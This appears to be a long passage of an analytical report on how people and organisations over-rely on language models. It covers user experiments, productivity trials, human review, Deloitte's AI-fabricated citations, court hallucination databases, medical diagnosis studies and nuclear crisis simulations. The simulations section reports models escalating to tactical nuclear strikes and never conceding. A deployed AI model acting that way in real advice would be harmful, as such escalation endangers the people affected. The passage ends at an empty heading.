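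The overreliance rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. With nothing added, people accepted 78% of wrong answers but only 67% of right ones.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question. The links led mostly to accurate and relevant pages, so even people who opened them often missed or disregarded the correction. Some of the benefit may be due to differences between the people who click and those who don't.

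Sources may influence people even when nobody opens them. Some participants said links made an answer seem more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers for lacking links. That habit would lead people to rely too little on a model that gives correct answers without links.

Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's output put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two-thirds, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with such a contradiction and 83% of those with a consistent explanation. Only three questions produced contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect those questions. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the effect on underreliance (rejecting right answers) is unknown.

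Software could give a similar warning by asking a model the same question several times and showing any differences between the answers. But this would rarely expose the errors of a model that repeats its mistakes, as GPT-6.2 Astra usually did in *Humanity's First Exam*.

Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced it only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. The population figures for Brazil allow a quick check, but an explanation of why one symptom suggests a pulled muscle may give the traveller nothing to check.

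### Answering before seeing the advice

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people stop and think before they accept a recommendation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a version in which people must make their own prediction before they see the system's output. They then notice when the two differ, whereas someone who sees the advice first may never form a separate view.

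*AI Watchdog* reports that in earlier experiments on single decisions, such designs reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three versions failed in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several reflection prompts in AI-assisted writing and found no significant differences in underreliance and few, if any, in overreliance.

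Everyone in the study by Bo and colleagues answered before seeing the model's advice, and many still chose badly between their own answer and the model's. On the logic problems, participants' accuracy rose from 36% to 46%, but it would have reached 62% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it. The study can't show how much answering first helped, because no group saw the advice straight away.

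A stronger version left out the model's final answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning. This made them more likely to keep their own answer on both tasks when the advice was bad. They also took significantly longer. By the broadest measure of reliance, it made people ignore more of the good advice about the jars, perhaps because some did not bother to finish the calculation.

A first guess also helps only if the person knows something about the subject, so the traveller's own guess about a blood clot may help very little. Another design, Evaluative AI, lists evidence for and against each possibility instead of recommending one. It might suit the traveller better, because seeing "recent long flight" listed as evidence for a clot could remind them of a flight they forgot to mention.

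## How organisations judge whether a model can be relied on

An organisation can collect far more evidence about a model than a single user can. It can look up benchmark scores, question the supplier, run a pilot, ask its staff and test the model on its own cases. All of this evidence can mislead, so many organisations also have a person review the output, which helps only if that person can find the mistakes.

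### Benchmarks and suppliers' claims

Benchmarks are standardised and, once built, cheap for anyone to rerun. Comparing different kinds of evidence, METR (2026) points out that benchmarks may cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and that a model may score higher on them than it would in ordinary work. Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot to answer patients' messages, including one from the traveller with the swollen calf. The clinic can learn little from a medical exam score about how the chatbot will handle a message that leaves out the flight, or how well the model will work in the clinic's own software.

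A supplier knows much more about its product than a buyer does, but it wants to sell it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes two cases brought by the US Federal Trade Commission. DoNotPay had marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence, and paid $193,000. Evolv sold a security scanner (not a language model) that failed to detect handguns, and had removed negative findings from a report it commissioned.

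An outside assessment is better evidence, but the supplier may still control what the public sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. METR disclosed the redactions, but a customer who receives only a supplier's summary may not know that anything is missing.

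### What a clean test can show

The clinic could avoid some of these problems by testing the chatbot on its own messages. Suppose staff check 100 answers and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. With an error rate of 1%, it would happen 37% of the time, so a clean test is quite likely even if one answer in 100 is wrong. To find the highest error rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence, we set the chance to 5%:

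(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases.

| Cases checked, with no errors | Highest error rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a chatbot answers 50,000 messages a year, an error rate of 3% means 1,500 wrong answers. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, staff would have to check about 3,000 answers, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each.

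The calculation assumes that the clinic picked the messages at random from those it will receive, and that staff recognise every error. If staff notice only 70% of errors and find none in 100 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%. Near-identical messages also provide less evidence than the same number of different ones, because a model's mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions.

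The test may include too few dangerous cases to give a useful estimate of the model's error rate on them. If only two of the 100 messages describe a blood clot, two correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 78% on those messages. The clinic should test many more clot messages and report those results separately. It should also repeat the test when the supplier changes the model or the clinic changes the harness, because the old result applies to a different system.

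### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

Asking staff whether a tool helps is cheaper than testing it, but staff may not know. The best-known evidence is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025.

Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years. They listed their tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI on each task. When they could, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the effect as

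S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted it for the predicted difficulty of the tasks.

The programmers' forecasts implied that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it. After the study, they believed it had taken 80 minutes, but the measured time was 119 minutes. Outside experts in economics had predicted a time saving of 39%, and those in machine learning had predicted 38%.

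The slowdown comes from the times the programmers themselves reported for each task. They got the overall comparison wrong, which is an easy mistake because nobody does the same task under both conditions and sees the difference.

The slowdown may not apply to other programmers, because those in the trial already knew their projects very well and the projects had high standards for new code. METR (2025) later wrote that people's poor estimates of the time saved were a much more robust finding from the trial than the claim that AI slows developers down.

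*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. The experiment included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

| Group | Measured change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Ten returning programmers, from August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
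| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR (2026) considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, so the experiment missed tasks on which AI might have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but the experiment is very weak evidence of how much faster. A company would also be wrong to cite the 2025 slowdown as a fact about current tools.

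Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much the value of their work increased were 1.4 to 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for things that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive data display in an hour when the project hardly needs one.

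METR also doubts the largest claims. Seven people gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater increase in value. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. The survey may not be representative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff and contacts were much more likely to take part.

### What a pilot counts

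A pilot that compares work records from before and after adoption does not depend on people's impressions, but it can measure the wrong thing. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) use data on 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them.

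After firms adopted AI agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of changes for review. The number of finished pieces of work did not clearly rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and a larger share of the changes needed revision, so the agents had moved some of the work from writing code to checking it. A pilot that judged the agents by lines of code or batches submitted would overstate how much they helped.

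The data end in March 2026, so the balance may differ with later models. The results are also averages over whole firms, including programmers who barely used the tools. Even so, a firm that wants to know whether a model helps should count finished, accepted work and include the time reviewers spend on it.

### Unchecked answers and trusted names

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The first figure is a share of people, so it does not mean that 66% of outputs go unchecked. Some of the unchecked outputs may also have been harmless, such as ideas for a presentation title.

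Another survey, which Blanchard and colleagues cite, found that workers with more confidence in AI reported doing less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported doing more. This is a correlation, so it does not show that confidence in AI causes people to think less critically.

An organisation may increase overtrust by putting its name on a model. A patient may assume that a clinic has checked what its chatbot tells people, especially if the clinic advertises it as reliable. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies relevant to models offered under an organisation's name, such as customer service chatbots and employers' internal assistants. They found that direct studies of these models in real use are rare, so it is still unclear whether a trusted name makes people check the answers less.

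Most of the 18 studies measured whether people followed wrong information, but few measured whether they doubted or tried to check it. This makes it hard to tell why a remedy fails. A patient who never doubts the chatbot needs a different remedy from one who looks for the clinic's guidelines and can't find them.

General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial with medical students, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. A clinic could write such descriptions from its own test results, for instance by telling nurses that the chatbot often misses a clot when the patient does not mention travel.

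A disclaimer does not necessarily protect the organisation. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible when its chatbot misled a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

### What human review assumes

If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, reviewers who catch nine errors in ten reduce the error rate to 0.5%. If they catch only two in ten, as people did in some of the laboratory experiments on wrong advice, the rate falls to 4%. Trained staff may do much better on their own subject, and an organisation can check this by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch.

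Reviewers need enough time to check each answer. A nurse with 20 seconds for each message can correct the spelling but can't look up the patient's history. Reviewers also need to know the subject well enough to notice plausible mistakes, including omissions.

Reviewers also need to be independent of the model and of each other. A nurse who reads the chatbot's reassuring reply first may never think of a clot. A second reviewer helps less than expected if each reviewer assumes the other has checked carefully.

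Finally, reviewers must be able to reject the model's answers. If every rejection delays the queue and counts against a reviewing nurse's targets, the nurse has a reason to approve doubtful answers. A very low rejection rate could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody feels free to reject its work.

Checking can also cost as much as doing the work. Suppose that a task takes w hours without a model. With a model, producing a draft takes g hours and checking it takes v, and people have to redo a share r of the drafts from scratch. The model saves time only if

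g + v + rw < w

For example, an analysis might take a person ten hours. If a model's draft takes one hour, checking it takes six, and a person has to redo one draft in five, the average is 1 + 6 + 2 = 9 hours. This saves one hour. If a proper check takes eight hours, the average rises to 11, and using the model wastes an hour. A manager who expected the work to take half as long will then be tempted to shorten the check.

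In that situation, the organisation could do the work without the model, or check only a sample and accept the limits described above. It could also use software for simple checks, such as adding up a column of figures or testing whether a link works, so that people have more time to check the argument. A working link does not show that the source supports the claim, so a person would still need to check that.

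### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for some welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

Emails that DEWR later released show there was little time for a final check. On 1 July, the department planned to send its last comments on 2 July and receive the finished report on 4 July. Its list of "formatting issues" included broken links in 11 footnotes. A broken link can be a sign of an invented source, though most of these were web addresses with a stray space. Other footnotes cited books and articles that do not exist, but the list did not mention them.

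Deloitte had cited a nonexistent book, attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, in six footnotes. An academic noticed the errors, and a journalist contacted the department on 22 August. That evening, Deloitte told the department that the errors were limited to footnotes and the reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation that the report attributed to a judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The order contains neither the quotation nor those paragraphs. Deloitte eventually had to correct its summary of the case in the main text too.

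According to letters from DEWR, the department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used AI to summarise the court case and to complete and format citations, without telling the department. On 2 September, Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR complained that Deloitte had never told it this and demanded repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

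Region reported that the department posted a corrected version on 3 October. In its apology of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". CFO Dive reported that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the original contract value.

The report had at least 141 footnotes. At five minutes each, someone could have looked them all up in about 12 hours, so the time needed for checking does not explain this failure. DEWR's staff went through the references line by line only after the journalist's questions. Before publication, each organisation could have assumed that the other had done so. The department also did not know that the report contained AI-generated citations, so it was poorly placed to ask about them.

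Deloitte and the department said the errors did not affect the report's findings. They may be right, since much of the review concerned a computer system rather than legal scholarship. But Deloitte replaced the nonexistent book with a real chapter in all six footnotes and left its conclusions unchanged. If a conclusion stays the same when its source changes, the citation provided little support for it, and readers had little reason to trust the conclusion because of the citation.

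A similar problem arose a year later in a study of university mergers for which Western Australia paid Deloitte A$166,000 (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). The study contained invented references and wrong totals, including A$399 million for two costs that added up to A$659 million. It is unclear whether AI caused the arithmetic errors. This time Deloitte had disclosed in the report that it used AI, but nobody caught the mistakes before publication. In Canada, Deloitte faced allegations that its healthcare report for a provincial government cited fake studies under real researchers' names (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*).

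### Could managers lose the ability to check?

Review also depends on skills that people may lose if they stop using them. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) summarises a theory by Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues about managers' practical wisdom, which comes from experience, reflection and dealing with people. They argue that managers under intense time pressure will use AI as a shortcut, ask fewer questions and gradually lose the ability to judge its answers. They call this "epistemic de-skilling".

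They also describe the opposite process, in which managers who must justify their decisions may use AI to test their reasoning and learn from working out what it fails to explain. Both processes are theoretical predictions, not measured effects. Researchers could test them by following managers with and without AI for several years, then comparing the decisions the two groups make when neither has access to it.

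If the theory is right, an organisation's review process could weaken while its written procedures stay the same. New staff are a particular concern because a manager who has never written such an analysis has no earlier skill to rely on.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

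These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Act covers both competence and the power to refuse, but sets no minimum time for a review. Its awareness requirement may also achieve little by itself. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

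Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers most federal departments, requires them to rate the likely impact of an automated system on a four-level scale before they use it. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. This makes clear who is responsible, but the person could still approve whatever the system recommends.

Rules of this kind apply to systems that an organisation knows it is using. DEWR has a committee that oversees its AI projects, according to an undated summary by ANU Cybernetics, and its policy includes human oversight. If a contractor uses an AI tool on its footnotes without telling anyone, such a committee cannot examine the tool.

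## Treating a model as an authority in medicine, law, policing and war

People treat a language model as an authority when they act on its recommendation because the model made it, without weighing the reasons for it. Patients do the same when they take an antibiotic because a doctor prescribed it, and they usually can't assess the doctor's reasons. Treating a model as an authority differs from overreliance, because someone can defer to a model and be right every time, or study its reasoning carefully and still accept a mistake.

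Deference is often sensible. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legal or political authority is legitimate if people act better on their own reasons by following it than by deciding for themselves. By that standard, a model doesn't have to be perfect. The traveller with the swollen calf should follow a chatbot if doing so leads to the right decision more often than the traveller's own judgement would and no better adviser is available.

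### The arguments for and against deference

The case for deference goes roughly like this:

1. The model is right more often than the person who would otherwise decide.
2. Its errors are tolerable.
3. Checking its answers adds little.
4. So people should act on its answers without checking them.

The claim about errors needs its own evidence, because a more accurate adviser can still do more harm. Suppose a doctor is wrong in 10% of cases and each error does 3 units of harm on average, while a model is wrong in 5% and each error does 10 units. The model makes half as many mistakes, but it does an average of 0.5 units of harm per patient, compared with 0.3 for the doctor.

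As a model improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change to wrong ones. Suppose the reviewer corrects 40% of the errors. If the model is right 80% of the time, review helps as long as the reviewer changes fewer than one in ten right answers to wrong ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, the limit is about one in 48. So a reviewer who improved an older model's answers can make a newer, more accurate model's answers worse.

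Critics of deferring to models have four main objections. A model that does well in tests may do worse in use. Many people may consult the same model and make the same mistake. There may be no one to hold responsible for the mistake. And the person who follows the model can't tell when it has failed.

People who can't tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones can't improve on it by overruling it, so the last objection is a reason to check the answers independently, for example with a blood test or in a law library. The objection about responsibility would hold even for a very accurate model. A hospital can question, retrain or dismiss a doctor who misses a clot, and the patient can sue, but if a model misses it, someone must have agreed beforehand to take responsibility.

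### Diagnosis in simulated cases

Medicine offers the best evidence that a model can outperform the available human. Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and summarised it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

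The test is more realistic than an exam question because the facts aren't given all at once. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Another model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a diagnosis counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the actual diagnosis.

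MAI-DxO is a harness that makes one language model play five doctors, who keep a ranked list of possible diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, watch the cost and check for inconsistencies. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% and ordered $7,850 worth of tests per case without the harness, compared with 79.9% and $2,397 with it.

The result supports deferring to the system only over a generalist who works alone on a written case. A family doctor would normally refer a baffling case to specialists, and Microsoft did not compare its system with specialist teams. The physicians improved from 22% to 36% with reference books, so the result also depends heavily on which "available human" the system is compared with. Nobody in the study treated a patient, but Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to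 the system.

An earlier study used records of real patients from the same hospital. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors at several points between arrival in the emergency department and admission. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, objected that the model had only given a second opinion on paper. It did not make decisions in real time or manage anyone's care.

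Models can also do poorly at the start of a diagnosis even when they usually get the final answer right. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on 29 standard cases. All of them reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the conditions that might explain the symptoms. That early list matters most for the traveller, because a clot has to be on it before anyone will order a scan.

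### When the public consults the model

An Oxford trial tested whether people without medical training benefit from this kind of skill. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Each person named the conditions they had considered and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

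| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person names one in the final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person chooses the right course of action | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

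People given a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

The table shows two losses, and the first came from the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the person's opening message left out important information, and the person supplied more later in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got advice to seek emergency care.

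The second, larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only a little better than at random.

In the trial, someone who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have included a relevant one about 69% of the time, twice as often as the participants did. The scoring favors that strategy, because one relevant condition in a long list was enough. Still, participants often had the right answer on the screen and left it out, so they were not simply deferring too much. This complicates the usual reading of the trial as a warning against trusting chatbots. The trial is strong evidence that a model's performance on its own may not carry over to the people using it, but it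 does not support the idea that laypeople's own checking would fix the problem.

Ordinary testing would have missed the problem. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them, and language models playing patients did better than people and varied less. The gatekeeper in Microsoft's test has the same weakness, because it answers accurately and in clinical language. However, MAI-DxO asks its own questions, which should help when a patient forgets to mention a long flight. The Boston study may show how much this helps. Newer models may also be better at drawing out missing facts, but we can't determine this from the Oxford results.

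### Confident health answers

BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) summarises a February 2025 test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Researchers asked the chatbots 250 questions on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, meaning that someone who followed them without professional advice could plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. The chatbots worded nearly all their answers confidently and refused only two questions.

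The 50% figure comes from questions that the researchers wrote to push the chatbots towards misinformation, on subjects where it is common, so it is not an error rate for everyday use. The summary also names the products but not the model versions, which are all nearly two years old. The finding about tone, that the bad answers came with hardly any warning, is more useful because it concerns what a reader could have noticed.

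*If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), a chapter about museum chatbots, describes an experiment by Shekar and colleagues (2025) in which people compared medical answers from doctors with answers from GPT-3, a very old language model, without knowing which was which. The chapter reports that participants, even medical experts, tended to prefer the model's answers. Participants also said they were inclined to follow answers that physicians had rated as inaccurate. That inclination is the evidence of overtrust here, because preferring a model's answer is not a mistake if the answer is good.

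The same chapter cites a 2023 survey in which 78% of participants were willing to use ChatGPT to diagnose themselves, and treats this as willingness to ask ChatGPT instead of a doctor. Willingness to use a tool doesn't show that people would skip the doctor, or that they misjudge how reliable it is.

The medical studies show that models can beat generalists on written cases and that people can fail to benefit from using them. The studies used invented or past cases, and none measured injuries. Chatbots have very probably harmed some of the many people who ask them about their health, but these studies can't show how much, or whether the harm outweighs the benefit to people who would otherwise have had no advice.

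### Invented cases in court

Courts have produced the most detailed public record of what happens when people trust a model's output without checking it. In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, began a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. It had 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for Britain, which had 76 confirmed or suspected cases by September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*).

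The number of recorded cases has started to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and credits better models and tools for most of the decline. The latest figures will probably rise, since decisions can take time to reach the database. It grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases are from the fourth quarter, so some of the additions must be from earlier quarters.

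Charlotin doesn't consider invented citations a major problem, given how few cases there are. That may be right, but the database contains only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations passed unnoticed, so we can't calculate an error rate from the count.

In October, Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, broke down the 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587. When lawyers had to pay, the median amount was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, which includes the other side's legal costs.

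Some penalties were not only financial. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a judge who removed a lawyer from a case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs. Judges often punished concealment more harshly than the original mistake. One court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

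Invented material has reached criminal cases too. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian article quoted by the blogger guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

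The case for deferring to a model on legal citations is very weak, because checking one takes only a few minutes in a legal database, which doesn't invent cases. Even if only 1% of a model's citations are false, a brief with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one false citation, assuming the errors are independent. Citations from specialist products need checking too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that search real documents hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

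The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, so the objection that nobody answers for a model's errors mostly fails in law. Yet thousands of false citations got through. Being held responsible afterwards gives lawyers a reason to check, but it doesn't ensure that a lawyer with a deadline will do so. Responsibility can also be hard to divide. In a Delaware case, three lawyers broke the rules, but the judge fined only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

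As invented cases become rarer, errors may become harder to spot. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in place. A search for the case name would catch a nonexistent precedent, but somebody has to read the judgment to catch a real precedent with an invented meaning.

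### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the following month. West Midlands Police had advised that the match was high risk. The force's intelligence report mentioned trouble connected with an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham, but no such match had taken place.

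The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told members of Parliament that the mistake came from an ordinary web search and that the force did not use AI for this. In January 2026, he wrote to them that the mistake had in fact come from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that runs on language models. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired within days.

The invented match was one item in a longer case for the ban, so it would be wrong to say that Copilot caused it. The police inspectorate found that, more broadly, the force had looked for evidence to support a conclusion it already favoured. A chatbot's mistake is particularly damaging in that setting, because nobody has a reason to check an answer that fits the expected conclusion. The argument for deferring to a model that outperforms people doesn't apply here, since the officers only needed a fixture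 list, which would have exposed the error in a minute.

The incident is stronger evidence about accountability. Several people read the report before the decision, with no way of knowing that one of its claims came from a chatbot. The force's leader gave Parliament the wrong explanation. As with Deloitte's footnotes, outsiders found the mistake, but only after the supporters had missed the match.

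In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred image from a shop's camera. He spent about 30 hours in custody. The software was not a language model, but the officers made a similar mistake by treating a lead from a machine as evidence. Detroit later agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based on such a match alone.

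### Nuclear crises played by language models

Most of the public evidence about language models in war comes from simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced its intentions and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

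At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or made a real concession, however badly it was losing, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive in those with a deadline.

The deadline result may matter most to anyone thinking of consulting such a model. A ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended scenarios would have concluded that it was cautious, a clear example of how test performance may not transfer. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also found hard-to-predict escalation in all five models it tested, though those models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now very old.

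Payne's results don't show that a language model in a government would start a nuclear war. The models were not told of any real victims, and the game offered nuclear options every turn. No people played the same game, so we can't tell whether human players would have been more careful. The models also made the decisions themselves, whereas a real leader could ignore a model's advice. And to give that advice, a model would have to predict what an attack or a concession would change, but unaided models were poor at predicting the effects of actions in CivWorldBench.

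People may not ignore such advice as readily as we hope. *If These Walls Could Talk* mentions an experiment by Holbrook and colleagues (2024) in which people looked at briefly shown images, decided whether they saw enemies or civilians, and chose whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed. When it disagreed, people changed their decision in most cases. The robot was not a language model, the participants were not soldiers and nothing was at stake. But the robot's advice was random, so every change of mind came from treating the machine as an authority.

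### What reports from real wars establish

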